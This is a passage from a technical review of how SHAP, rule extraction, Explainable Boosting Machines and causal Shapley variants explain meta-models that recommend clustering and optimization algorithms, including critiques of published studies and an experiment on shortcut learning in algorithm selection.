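Finding such flaws requires evidence from outside the trained model. For the detector, one could record harmless traffic and attacks with equal windows and measure its accuracy again. For the column count, we already have this evidence because adding columns of zeros changes tree 3's vote but not the clusters.

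## What have SHAP and rule extraction found in real meta-models?

Camilo da Silva and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of clustering recommenders. They reviewed 22 systems, then applied decision predicate graphs (DPGs) to four of them and SHAP to two. They conclude that a few meta-features drive most recommendations and that builders can leave out many of the others. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first.

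### Four systems out of 22

The 22 systems date from 2008 onward and draw on collections of 5 to 6,130 datasets. Fifteen use statistical meta-features, nine use landmarkers and four use complexity measures. A system could be analyzed only if it contained a trained meta-model (some only look up similar past datasets) and its builders had published enough for others to reconstruct it. Many systems failed the second condition, so the four that qualified for analysis may not be typical.

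| System | Meta-features | Predicate with the highest LRC | Tenth-highest LRC as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoClust | Internal validity scores only | Silhouette above −0.24 | 77% |
| AutoCluster | Simple, statistical, model-based | Standard deviation of the columns' interquartile ranges above 0.78 | 36% |
| ML2DAC | Mostly statistical | Standard deviation of the columns' means above 0.52 | 33% |
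| PoAC | Five families, including complexity | Average interquartile range above 0.12 | 81% |

The highest local reaching centrality (LRC) is 33.05 in AutoClust and 0.74 in AutoCluster. Because weighted LRCs aren't comparable between models, we calculated the shares in the last column within each system.

### What the graphs put first

Seven of AutoCluster's ten highest-ranked predicates test statistical meta-features, as do eight of ML2DAC's. PoAC's top ten contains three statistical predicates, three landmarking, three information-theoretic and one simple. AutoClust uses only landmarkers. No complexity measure appears in any top ten, although PoAC and ML2DAC both compute some. Camilo da Silva and colleagues call the concentration of influence striking, and suggest that complexity measures may take too much computation or be too unstable to be useful.

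The following objections are ours. In AutoClust and PoAC, the ten leading predicates have nearly equal LRCs. The normalized scores in the appendix make the drop look much steeper, with PoAC's tenth predicate at 0.46. According to the appendix, these scores were divided by the maximum, but they fit min-max scaling, which gives the lowest predicate 0 and the highest 1. That scaling spreads even nearly equal values across the full range from 0 to 1. If we reverse it, the lowest LRC in each system is about 64% of the highest.

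The text also ranks the Dunn index and the COP index mostly at the bottom for AutoClust, but two of AutoClust's ten leading predicates test COP and two test "DI", presumably the Dunn index.

The absence of complexity measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four systems never had any. PoAC has three among the 26 meta-features in the study's overview, and its top ten predicates use seven different meta-features. Seven meta-features picked at random from the 26 would miss all three complexity measures 37% of the time. The time needed to compute these measures can't explain why they rank low, because a tree learner doesn't consider computing time when it chooses a split.

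A ranking of predicates can also understate the importance of complexity measures, as it may have done with the credit score in the loan example. Complexity measures are continuous, so a forest can split on them often, at many different thresholds, without any single test reaching the top ten.

It is also unclear how closely the analyzed models match the original systems. The appendix lists 24 meta-features implemented in AutoCluster, including the Hopkins statistic and several measures of skewness and kurtosis. Seven of AutoCluster's ten leading predicates involve features that aren't on this list, such as the average eigenvalue. The ranking may therefore not explain the original AutoCluster, and it is worth checking which inputs that system uses before relying on the ranking.

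Some of the leading predicates may be shortcuts. If we convert every column of a dataset from meters to centimeters, the standard deviation of the column means grows by a factor of 100, which can easily push it past ML2DAC's threshold of 0.52. But every distance between rows grows by the same factor, so the silhouette of any grouping stays the same. A meta-model that relies on such a feature can therefore change its recommendation just because the units changed.

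### SHAP on ML2DAC and PoAC

ML2DAC's meta-model chooses the internal validity score that the system uses to judge candidate clusterings, rather than choosing a clustering algorithm directly. The options are the silhouette, the Calinski–Harabasz index, COP and DBCV, which is designed for density-based clusters. The largest SHAP values are for predictions of DBCV and Calinski–Harabasz, the scores the meta-model recommends most often. Camilo da Silva and colleagues found that two measures of spread mainly affect the recommendation of DBCV, while the variation in the columns' variances and correlations mainly affects that of Calinski–Harabasz.

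They infer that ML2DAC implicitly favors these two scores. That may be true, but a simpler possible explanation is that COP was rarely the best choice in the training collection. Its predicted probability would then be close to zero for nearly every dataset, and SHAP would have little to divide. Counting how often each score was best in the collection would show whether the training data accounts for the apparent preference.

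PoAC predicts the adjusted Rand index of a candidate pipeline from meta-features and internal validity scores. On its recommended pipelines for 25 real datasets, the silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores stood out, with SHAP values of up to +0.5. Higher silhouette scores usually raised the prediction. High Davies–Bouldin scores usually lowered it. They indicate worse clustering, with clusters that are more spread out relative to the distances between them. The number of columns had SHAP values below 0.1, although a test on it ranks seventh by LRC.

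For a dataset called thy, the study compares two pipelines:

| Predicted adjusted Rand index | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| 0.871 | Silhouette +0.45; smaller positive contributions from Davies–Bouldin and two other features |
| 0.336 | Weaker influence of silhouette and Davies–Bouldin; small contributions from two measures of sparsity |

Camilo da Silva and colleagues interpret this as PoAC dynamically adjusting which features it relies on. But the trained model is the same in both cases, while its inputs differ. Its trees can apply different tests depending on whether the silhouette score is low or high.

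Explaining why PoAC prefers the first pipeline means explaining the 0.535 difference between the two predictions. If the silhouette contributed almost nothing to the lower prediction, it accounts for about 0.45 of that difference, or 84%, and PoAC did little more here than prefer the clustering with the better silhouette. One check would be to compare PoAC's choices on many datasets with those of a program that always picks the highest silhouette. On the intertwined spirals described earlier, such a program would have preferred the useless grouping.

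### The kurtosis example

The illustration from which we adapted the three trees has more meta-features. A shop has data on its customers' movements, and PoAC recommends DBSCAN. Camilo da Silva and colleagues give these scores:

| Meta-feature | LRC of its predicate | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | 1.66 | +0.24 |
| Standard deviation of interquartile ranges | 1.55 | +0.17 |
| Silhouette | 1.38 | +0.15 |
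| Davies–Bouldin | 1.22 | not listed |
| Average kurtosis | 0.96 | +0.12 |
| Number of numeric columns | not listed | −0.06 |

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The researchers argue that it has little to do with density-based clustering, and that comparing the two methods shows it has limited influence on this recommendation despite being prominent in the graph. They call its SHAP value a "minor contribution".

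We don't think the numbers show this. Kurtosis has a SHAP value of +0.12, four fifths of the silhouette's +0.15, and they interpret the silhouette's value as a penalty for centroid-based methods such as k-means. The two methods also agree fairly well about kurtosis, whose LRC is 58% of Hopkins's and whose SHAP value is 50%. For the silhouette the figures are 83% and 63%, so the methods differ more on the silhouette than on kurtosis, the feature the example is meant to expose.

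The suspicion about kurtosis therefore comes from ideas about clustering, not from a conflict between SHAP and the graph. But kurtosis might be a sensible reason to prefer DBSCAN. Heavy tails often mean outliers, which can pull the centers of k-means clusters away from where most points lie, while DBSCAN can label them as noise. Testing this would require data with and without outliers.

The example also uses the SHAP values to justify DBSCAN's distance setting of 0.4, but these values explain only the predicted suitability of DBSCAN. To explain the setting, one would have to compare the prediction for 0.4 with the prediction for another distance.

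### Removing meta-features

If a meta-model relies on only a few features, its builders should be able to remove the rest. Camilo da Silva and colleagues tested this on PoAC. They trained one random forest on all of its meta-features, another on the 24 whose LRCs were not negligible, and a third on the ten with the highest average LRC. They evaluated each forest by ten-fold cross-validation on 100 synthetic datasets and measured how long its features took to compute for 6,000 datasets.

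| Meta-features | RMSE | R² | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.0735 | 0.8644 | 4 h 54 min |
| 24 | 0.0782 | 0.8465 | 4 h 49 min |
| 10 | 0.0825 | 0.8291 | under 7 min |

RMSE (root mean squared error) is a typical size of the error. R² compares the errors with those of always predicting the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average and negative for worse ones.

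The experiment shows that PoAC's meta-features are highly redundant, at least on synthetic data. The researchers say the smallest set, ten of the 39 meta-features, preserves over 95% of the accuracy, which matches the ratio of the two R² values. However, the unexplained share of the variation rises by 26%, from 0.1356 to 0.1709.

We also think the study doesn't establish whether LRC is a good way to choose the ten features, because it doesn't report results for ten chosen at random, the ten with the largest SHAP values or the ten that are quickest to compute. When many features are near-duplicates, a random ten might do almost as well.

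The middle row of the table gives the ranking little support. Dropping the 15 features with negligible LRCs raised the RMSE by 0.0047, and dropping 14 higher-ranked features as well raised it by only another 0.0043. If LRC measured usefulness well, the first cut should have raised the RMSE much less than the second. The table gives no margins of error, so the two increases may not differ, but they don't show that the first 15 features were dispensable.

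The first cut also saved only five minutes. Almost all the time saved came from the second cut, which removed features whose LRCs weren't negligible. LRC doesn't take computing time into account, so it was luck that the slow features ranked in the middle and not in the top ten.

The savings are also modest for a single user, since 4 hours and 54 minutes across 6,000 datasets is about three seconds per dataset. A large dataset could take much longer, and the reduction might matter there.

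Another drawback of choosing features by their average LRC is that a feature's less central predicates can lower its rank. Suppose one feature has a single predicate with an LRC of 3.0, and another has four, with LRCs of 3.4, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0. The second feature has the most central predicate and appears in more predicates, but it ranks lower because its average is 2.35.

Builders who want to save time can directly measure how long each meta-feature takes to compute. *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (Alcobaça and de Carvalho, 2025) selected meta-features this way before training, keeping only those with a median computing time below a tenth of a second.

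### Hard datasets and good pipelines

Alcobaça and de Carvalho built a meta-model that predicts how well a combination of preprocessing method and classifier will perform on a classification dataset. It covers 208 combinations, from 13 preprocessing options and 16 classifiers. They used 157 datasets for training and kept 40 for testing. Of the five types of model they tried, a random forest did best, with an R² of 0.73 in cross-validation on the training datasets. Its performance leveled off at about 25 features and was clearly worse with one or five, so more features were useful here than the ten in PoAC.

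The feature with the highest average absolute SHAP value is the number of internal nodes per row in a decision tree fitted to the dataset. A high value, meaning the tree needs many splits, lowers the prediction. Two features that record the past performance of pipeline combinations raise the prediction when they are high. Three entropy measures are also in the top ten, and high entropy lowers the prediction.

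These results explain well why the meta-model predicts poor performance on some datasets, but much less about why it ranks one pipeline above another. Like the overlap in the invented example of DBSCAN and k-means, the number of tree nodes is the same for all 208 combinations on a dataset, so it can affect the ranking only by interacting with features that differ between pipelines.

R² can hide the same problem. Suppose the average scores of datasets have a standard deviation of 0.15, while the scores of different pipelines on the same dataset have a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that predicts each dataset's average perfectly, and gives every pipeline the same score, has an R² of

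0.15² / (0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.90.

It would be an excellent predictor and useless as a recommender.

Alcobaça and de Carvalho have separate evidence that their meta-model can tell pipelines apart. On the 40 test datasets, they limited a random search to the combinations with the top 5% of predicted scores. This cut the running time by about 89%, and after ten hours the results were statistically tied with those of the full search. However, three classifiers (gradient boosting, extra trees and AdaBoost) made up about 60% of those on the shortlists. A fixed shortlist of combinations that usually do well might have saved nearly as much time without using any information about the dataset. A SHAP analysis of the difference between the best and second-best pipeline would show how much the dataset's features contributed to that difference.

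An earlier paper, *Explaining Meta-Features Importance in Meta-Learning Through Shapley Values* (Garouani, Ahmad and Bouneffa, 2023), described 400 datasets by 41 meta-features and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. It took the meta-features with the largest reconstruction errors and used KernelSHAP to find which meta-features affected their reconstruction. This shows how the meta-features relate to one another, but it doesn't explain the choice of algorithm, which was not part of the analysis.

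They then used the results to select features for a recommender that looks up similar past datasets. Going by the published accuracies, the selected features did better on 16 of 20 benchmark datasets and worse on four, with an average gain of about 1.2 percentage points. (The table marks a fifth dataset, shuttle, as a loss, but its accuracy rose from 0.9649 to 0.9680.) Again, they report no comparison with a random selection of features.

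A year earlier, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FIND*, had explained an algorithm recommender more directly. They applied integrated gradients to a neural network with two hidden layers. This method adds up the slope of the output along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Like other gradient methods, it doesn't work on tree ensembles, so it doesn't suit most of the meta-models discussed here.

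### When there is little to explain

A SHAP plot looks much the same whether the meta-model predicts well or badly, so the first thing to check is whether the meta-model has learned anything.

The evidence is mixed. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For each pair of methods, they trained a random forest on a few meta-features, mostly complexity measures, to predict the difference in performance between the two. The difference is a good target because a dataset's general difficulty largely cancels out.

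The forests nearly always achieved a positive R² on the 137 regression datasets, except for pairs of very similar methods, but they rarely did on the 79 classification datasets. For classification, the meta-model's predictions of how much better one classifier would do than another were usually no more accurate than the average difference. SHAP values for such a model would correctly describe its calculations, but we could learn almost nothing from them about which classifier suits which dataset.

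Billa and colleagues conclude that classification performance is inherently hard to predict from current meta-features. Part of the reason may be that they had fewer datasets for classification than for regression. With 79 classification datasets and five-fold cross-validation, each forest learned from about 63. Training the regression meta-models on 79 randomly chosen datasets would show how much of the gap between regression and classification comes from this difference in size. The classification tasks were also all binary, so the result may not apply to problems with many classes.

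The researchers also predicted the average performance of all methods on a dataset, with an R² of 0.64 for regression and 0.28 for classification. Complexity measures were the most important features in both cases, including the error of a nearest-neighbor prediction and, for classification, the overlap between classes. In the clustering systems, complexity measures are missing from the top ranks. But these measures use the true labels or outcomes, which the owner of a new clustering dataset doesn't have. I would be cautious about the ranking for classification, since that model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

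More data doesn't always solve the problem. Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, trained a separate model for each of four datasets to predict performance from an XGBoost classifier's settings and choices such as how many rows to use. They had between 4,421 and 11,077 runs per dataset:

| Dataset | Best R² |
|---|---|
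| Adult Income | 0.92 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.70 |
| Phishing Websites | 0.43 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.42 |

One study used SHAP to see which settings mattered. For Adult Income, the SHAP values are a reasonable guide to what affected performance in those runs. For Breast Cancer, the model leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so a setting with a small SHAP value may still matter.

PoAC's comparatively good R² of 0.86 comes from synthetic datasets, while the SHAP analysis uses 25 real ones. PoAC's accuracy on those 25 would better indicate how useful its explanations are.

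### A meta-model that people can read

Some meta-models don't need SHAP or rule extraction. *Model-Driven Root Cause Analysis for Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes one that predicts a decision tree's accuracy from the dataset's properties and the tree's settings. It was trained on 81,000 runs, which paired each of 270 datasets with each of 300 groups of settings. Its R² was 0.90 and its mean absolute error was 0.030.

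The meta-model is an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which has the form

*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Here *c* is a constant, each *fᵢ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a table of joint effects for a selected pair. The program learns the curves by boosting, but the result is a sum that anyone can look up and add. The score of our three trees fits this form exactly:

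- Add 2/3 if Hopkins is above 0.8 and the silhouette is at most 0.
- Add 1/3 if the silhouette is at most 0 and there are at most 10 columns.

These two lines contain everything the model computes. SHAP would add only a comparison with the average. If an EBM has no terms for pairs of features, a feature's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. If it has such terms, the SHAP values hide the joint effects that the model shows separately.

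*Model-Driven Root Cause Analysis for Trustworthy AI* also examines ten runs, five with high accuracy and five with low. Fewer than three features usually dominated the prediction. Low overlap between classes and balanced class sizes accounted for most of the successes, and severe imbalance was a common factor in the failures. The tree's settings mattered less than these properties of the data.

The meta-model's high R² of 0.90 applies to new datasets only if the researchers kept whole datasets out of training. Its 81,000 rows cover only 270 datasets. If runs on the same dataset appear in both the training and the test data, the model can identify the dataset from its properties and base its prediction on how well trees usually do on it. The useless recommender in our earlier calculation also achieved an R² of 0.90. Since the settings had only secondary effects here, it would help to know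 how often the EBM picks a good group of settings for a dataset that was not in its training data.

Readability also depends on the number of terms. The Software Engineering For Distributed Systems Group's *Article published at Innovations in Systems and Software Engineering* announces a follow-up that uses three meta-features (class overlap, class imbalance and sparsity) plus the settings, and extends the approach to a type of neural network. Three curves for the dataset are easy to study, but an EBM that used the 249 meta-features of the clustering benchmark by Xiao and colleagues would have 249 curves, too many for anyone to find a simple reason for a recommendation.

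An EBM makes post-hoc explanation unnecessary only if the EBM itself makes the recommendations. If a company uses a random forest instead, an EBM trained on the same past runs doesn't explain the forest's recommendations, so the company would still need SHAP or exact rules.

An EBM is a fairly promising option for builders who can still choose their meta-model. Predicting performance is a regression task, and EBMs ranked first of nine interpretable regression methods in the comparison by Billa and colleagues. That comparison didn't include forests or ordinary boosting, so it doesn't show how much less accurate an EBM would be than those models. Training both an EBM and a forest on a hundred or so past datasets takes little time. The builder can hold out whole datasets, compare the pipelines each model recommends for them, and use the forest only if its pipelines perform clearly better.

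## Can an attribution be read as a cause?

The curves of an Explainable Boosting Machine show exactly how its predictions change with each meta-feature. They don't show what would happen if someone changed the dataset. People who say that a system recommends DBSCAN "because of" the column count could be making either of two causal claims:

- Changing this input would change the model's output.
- Changing this property of the dataset would change which algorithm does well on it.

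In the three-tree example, the claim about the model is true for the column count, but the claim about the algorithms depends on which columns the owner adds. Columns of zeros make no difference to either algorithm. Eight columns of random noise could easily change which one performs better, because they change the distances between points.

SHAP and rules can support a causal claim about the model. The software calculates an interventional SHAP value by changing inputs and rerunning the model, so a nonzero value proves that changing the feature changes the output for at least some inputs. It doesn't prove this for the dataset being explained. For example, when the silhouette is high, changing the Hopkins statistic alone doesn't change the output, even though its SHAP value is nonzero. An exact rule shows whether changing the feature changes the output for every input, while a surrogate's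 rule only predicts this and has to be checked on the model.

Neither SHAP nor the extracted rules support a causal claim about the algorithms, because both explain a model trained on past results, and nobody altered the datasets behind those results and reran the algorithms.

### Changing a dataset moves many meta-features at once

Meta-features are measurements of a dataset, while the algorithms run on the dataset itself. Changing the silhouette value in the list of meta-features can therefore change the recommendation without affecting how well DBSCAN clusters the data.

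To lower the real silhouette, the owner would have to alter the data. Bending compact clusters into long interlocking bands would probably help DBSCAN relative to k-means, while pushing them together until they overlap would probably hurt it, because DBSCAN would merge the clusters. Both changes lower the silhouette, so lowering it has no single effect on which algorithm wins. Both also shift the Hopkins statistic, the Davies–Bouldin score and many other features, whereas SHAP's calculation changes the silhouette while holding the other features fixed.

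It makes more sense to ask about properties that someone can set when creating data, such as the curvature of the clusters, the distance between them or the share of outliers.

### Confounders, proxies and suppressors

A meta-feature can predict an algorithm's success without having any effect on it.

A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome. Suppose most of the narrow datasets in a collection are GPS tracks, which form long curved bands. The type of data then explains both the small number of columns and DBSCAN's success. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which hidden factors determine both the features and the outcome. In their simulation, six features improve predictions and affect the prediction function's output, but changing any of them in the world would not change the outcome.

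A proxy is a feature that predicts well because it tracks something else that matters, and it is useful for as long as that link holds. For example, the silhouette score of a quick k-means run is a proxy for the shape of the clusters.

A suppressor carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions by accounting for irrelevant variation in another feature. Suppose the Hopkins statistic tended to be higher for tables with many columns, even when the data clumped no more than usual. A good meta-model would then use the column count to correct the Hopkins statistic, and SHAP would attribute part of the prediction to the column count. Unlike a shortcut, this correction would also work on new datasets. An odd feature near the top of a ranking therefore does not always mean that the meta-model is flawed.

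### A large breakfast that seems to lower the risk of diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a suppressor can mislead people who read SHAP values as causes. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this simulation, breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes.

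Take a patient with a glucose reading of 139 and a carbohydrate intake of 100. From the formula we can calculate the probability of diabetes given what we know:

| What we know | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.150 |
| carbohydrates | 0.150 |
| glucose | 0.566 |
| both | 0.016 |

A reading of 139 is high, but the breakfast accounts for 40 of it. The remaining 99 is closer to the 85 we expect without diabetes than to the 125 we expect with it.

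Learning the carbohydrate intake first leaves the probability unchanged, and learning it last lowers the probability by 0.550. Its conditional Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.275. A reader could easily conclude from the negative value that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The value is negative because glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here breakfast and diabetes. The two are unrelated in the population but related among patients with the same glucose reading, because the more of the reading breakfast explains, the less is left for diabetes to explain.

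Martin and Haufe's correction treats the already known features as if someone had set them, while still treating the feature under study as an observation. If a doctor had set the glucose level to 139 with an infusion, it would tell us nothing about breakfast or diabetes, and learning the carbohydrate intake would not change the probability. The corrected values for our patient are:

| | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum |
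|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley values | −0.275 | 0.141 | −0.134 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

The correction removes the false impression about breakfast, but the corrected values no longer add up to −0.134, the difference between the patient's probability and the average. The only nonzero value is positive, even though this patient is very unlikely to have diabetes. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values don't add up in general and argue that the correction requires this.

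The negative value also described the model correctly. A model that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate intake should lower its estimate if the glucose reading is the same after a larger breakfast. It would predict less accurately without the carbohydrate intake. The correction is therefore better suited to a question about diabetes than to one about the model.

In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and also directly affects two blood sugar measurements. A high index gets negative conditional Shapley values even though it raises the risk, while its corrected values are positive.

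Looking at each feature alone would avoid colliders but miss joint effects. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it.

The cc-Shapley method needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It also fits two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, so in its present form it could not handle the 249 meta-features in the benchmark of Xiao and colleagues.

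### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Earlier proposals also use a causal graph. In 2020, Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values, whose value function is the model's average output when we set the known features and let any downstream features respond. The same year, Christopher Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional averages but use only orders of the features in which causes come before their effects.

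The coin example from the discussion of value functions shows how much depends on the graph. The model outputs *x₁* and ignores *x₂*, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in the case to explain. There is 0.5 to divide:

| Assumed causal graph | Causal: *x₁*, *x₂* | Asymmetric: *x₁*, *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁* causes *x₂* | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| *x₂* causes *x₁* | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

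The model and the data are the same in every row, so we cannot use them to choose a row. If *x₂* causes *x₁*, the asymmetric version gives all the credit to *x₂*, which the model never uses. This makes sense as an account of where the value of *x₁* came from, but not as a description of the model.

The do-Shapley values of Yonghan Jung and colleagues explain the real outcome instead of the model's output. In the breakfast example, both features get zero because neither causes diabetes. If we took an algorithm's actual performance as the outcome, every meta-feature that only measures the data would also get zero, because it doesn't cause the performance. A more useful causal graph would have to include the properties that the meta-features measure, such as the curvature of the clusters.

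Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative value, because the model's output depends on it. An adapted form of asymmetric Shapley values gives breakfast zero, but it treats mediators (steps through which one variable affects another) inconsistently. A variable *X* gets credit if it affects the outcome through a mediator but gets zero if the outcome affects *X* through a mediator, although *X* may be just as informative in that case.

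### What goes wrong when a mediator is added

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, found further problems with mediators. They describe a bank that checks the credit of 90% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. The chances of approval are:

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
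|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 0.18 |
| Men | 0.045 | 0.90 |

Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejected her without checking it. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that her gender should therefore rank above her credit as a reason. With these two features as inputs, SHAP ranks credit higher, attributing 0.174 of the rejection to credit and 0.107 to gender. Causal SHAP still ranks credit above gender when the mediator, whether the applicant failed a credit check, is added. It gives 0.176 to credit, 0.097 to gender and 0.007 to the failed check.

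Causal SHAP gives no answer for Bob, a man with bad credit who failed the check. The calculation needs the average outcome for people with good credit who failed a check, and no such people exist. Trained trees would still return a number for this combination, so a user might never notice the problem.

Their other example is a chain in which *X* affects *M*, and *M* affects *Y*. All three have an average of 0.5 and a value of 1 in the case to explain. Causal SHAP has these problems:

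- When a model predicts *Y* from *X* and *M*, both get 0.25, though *X* acts only through *M*.
- When a model predicts *M* from *X* and *Y*, *Y* gets 0.125, though it doesn't cause *M*.
- When all three variables equal their averages, every value is zero, though the causal links are unchanged.

Not all of these results show a fault in the attributions. Good credit alone would raise Alice's chance of approval to 0.18, while being a man would raise it only to 0.045, so credit matters more to the prediction. The disagreement is about why the bank rejected her, which the prediction alone doesn't determine. Similarly, a model that predicts *M* from *Y* does use *Y*. Urbaniak and colleagues also acknowledge that ranking *M* above *X* is a convention. But the examples show that adding a causal graph to SHAP doesn't turn its values into causes of the outcome.

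The paper's method varies Alice's gender, sometimes while holding fixed that she never failed a check. It attributes 0.263 to gender and 0.199 to credit. The method needs much more than a causal graph, because it requires a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened.

### What a zero attribution implies

A zero seems easier to interpret than a ranking, but its meaning depends on the value function. Raskutti and colleagues point out that for most versions the guarantee runs in one direction only:

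| Version of SHAP | A feature certainly gets zero if | A zero doesn't rule out that |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | the model never uses it | the model uses it and the effects cancel |
| Conditional | learning it never changes the expected output, whatever else we know | it changes the expected output in ways that cancel |
| Causal | setting it never changes the expected output, whatever else we have set | it changes the expected output in ways that cancel |
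| Based on prediction error | learning it never improves predictions, whatever else we know | it affects the outcome without improving predictions |

Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that cancellation is common. It can happen in the last row when the models are fitted to a hundred or so datasets, but not if we use the best possible predictor for every set of features, because extra information then never increases the error.

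Nonzero values also need careful interpretation. For example, the version based on prediction error can give credit to a replaceable feature. In a chain from *X₁* through *X₂* and *X₃* to the outcome, *X₁* adds nothing once we know *X₃*, but it still gets credit because it improves predictions when we don't know *X₃*.

A zero in the table does not show that the same algorithm would remain better if the dataset changed. If every past dataset had few outliers, the trees would not have learned to test for them. Every version would then assign zero to the share of outliers, even if adding outliers to a new dataset would make k-means fail.

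### A shortcut that test accuracy did not reveal

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tested both causal claims in one experiment. Its meta-model recommends one of two algorithms, CMA-ES or Nelder–Mead, for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both algorithms only compare points to see which is lower, so stretching the function's values unevenly while keeping their order does not change how they search. For example, squaring the values 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which are still in the same order.

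The experiment had five steps:

1. Take 24 standard test functions, with 100 variants of each for training and ten others for testing.
2. Run both algorithms 31 times on every variant, and estimate how often CMA-ES finds the lower value.
3. Sample 500 points from each variant, rescale their values to between 0 and 1, compute 59 meta-features, and train a model to predict the result of step 2.
4. Stretch the values of each test variant with a random function that preserves their order.
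5. Run the algorithms again, recompute the meta-features, and compare the model's predictions with the results.

The algorithms performed identically on all 240 stretched variants, so the correct predictions were the same as before. Stretching changed 23 of the 59 meta-features and left the other 36 as they were. The R² values were:

| Meta-features | Original variants | Stretched variants |
|---|---|---|
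| All 59 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching doesn't change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 59, computed from ranks instead of values | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Values and ranks together | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.85 to 0.23 must come from the 23 changed meta-features, because nothing else in the model's input changed. The stretching that changed them altered the model's output but had no effect on which algorithm did better. The last row shows that adding reliable inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the model still relied on the other features when it had the rank-based ones. A random forest and an XGBoost model showed a similar fall, from 0.83 to 0.17, so the problem isn't specific to the neural network that Tanaka and colleagues mainly used.

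The 23 meta-features probably mix information relevant to the algorithms with irrelevant information, since the rank-based versions do better than the 36 alone.

The ordinary test didn't reveal this because its variants came from the same 24 functions as the training variants. The distribution of a function's values can identify the function, so a model can use that distribution to reproduce the function's result from training. Stretching the values disrupts this identification.

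The fall is well supported, even when Tanaka and colleagues allow for the choice of the 24 functions. The comparison with the 36 unchanged meta-features is less certain, because with that allowance the difference could be zero. Removing the shortcut also didn't make the model generalize to new functions. When they left out one function at a time and tested on it, R² was negative for every set of features, so always predicting the average would have done better.

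### Recognizing the problem instead of understanding it

Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, had already shown how far recognition alone can take a meta-model. The study used the same 24 functions, with 15 variants each, and meta-models that rank five algorithms. It measured their mistakes by the pairwise ranking error,

PRE = (number of pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs).

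Five algorithms form ten pairs, so an error of 0.3 means that three pairs are in the wrong order. A perfect ranking has an error of 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

Petelin compared standard meta-features with deliberately uninformative ones. To make an uninformative feature, one might multiply all the sampled values by 3, take their sines and average the results. These features ignore where the points lie, but they can still help identify the function. When the test variants came from functions in the training set, the errors were approximately:

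| Basis for the ranking | Error |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 |
| Average ranks in the training data, no features | 0.30 |
| Uninformative features | 0.13 |
| Standard meta-features | 0.10 |
| The function's number in the benchmark | 0.05 |

The best input was a label that gives no information about how hard a function is and doesn't exist for a new function. When Petelin held out whole functions, the advantage disappeared, and every method except random ordering had about the same error.

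This shows that success on variants of known problems isn't evidence that a meta-model uses the properties that matter. It doesn't prove that standard meta-features are useless, since 23 functions are few to learn from. Clustering meta-models could have the same problem if a few generators produced most of a collection, because a random split would put nearly identical datasets in both the training and test sets.

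Petelin found a related problem when a meta-model predicts how far an algorithm's best value lies from the true minimum. A single feature, the range of the function's values, reduced the error by orders of magnitude compared with predicting the average, but it didn't improve the ranking of the algorithms. SHAP would put this feature first even though it doesn't help choose an algorithm.

In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on one benchmark and tested them on others, including problems from robotics and drone navigation. For problems with six variables, the forests mostly failed to beat a simple baseline on other benchmarks. The clearest exception was a forest trained on a synthetic benchmark and tested on drone problems, which improved on the baseline by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did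 much worse when the researchers rescaled the values first. They suggest that rescaling removed useful information, so scale may not always be a shortcut. Possibly, though, one algorithm was best for most of the drone problems, and the forest happened to choose it because of their unusual scale. When the researchers merged all the benchmarks for training and testing, every model beat the baseline.

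### Why a correct explanation would include the shortcut

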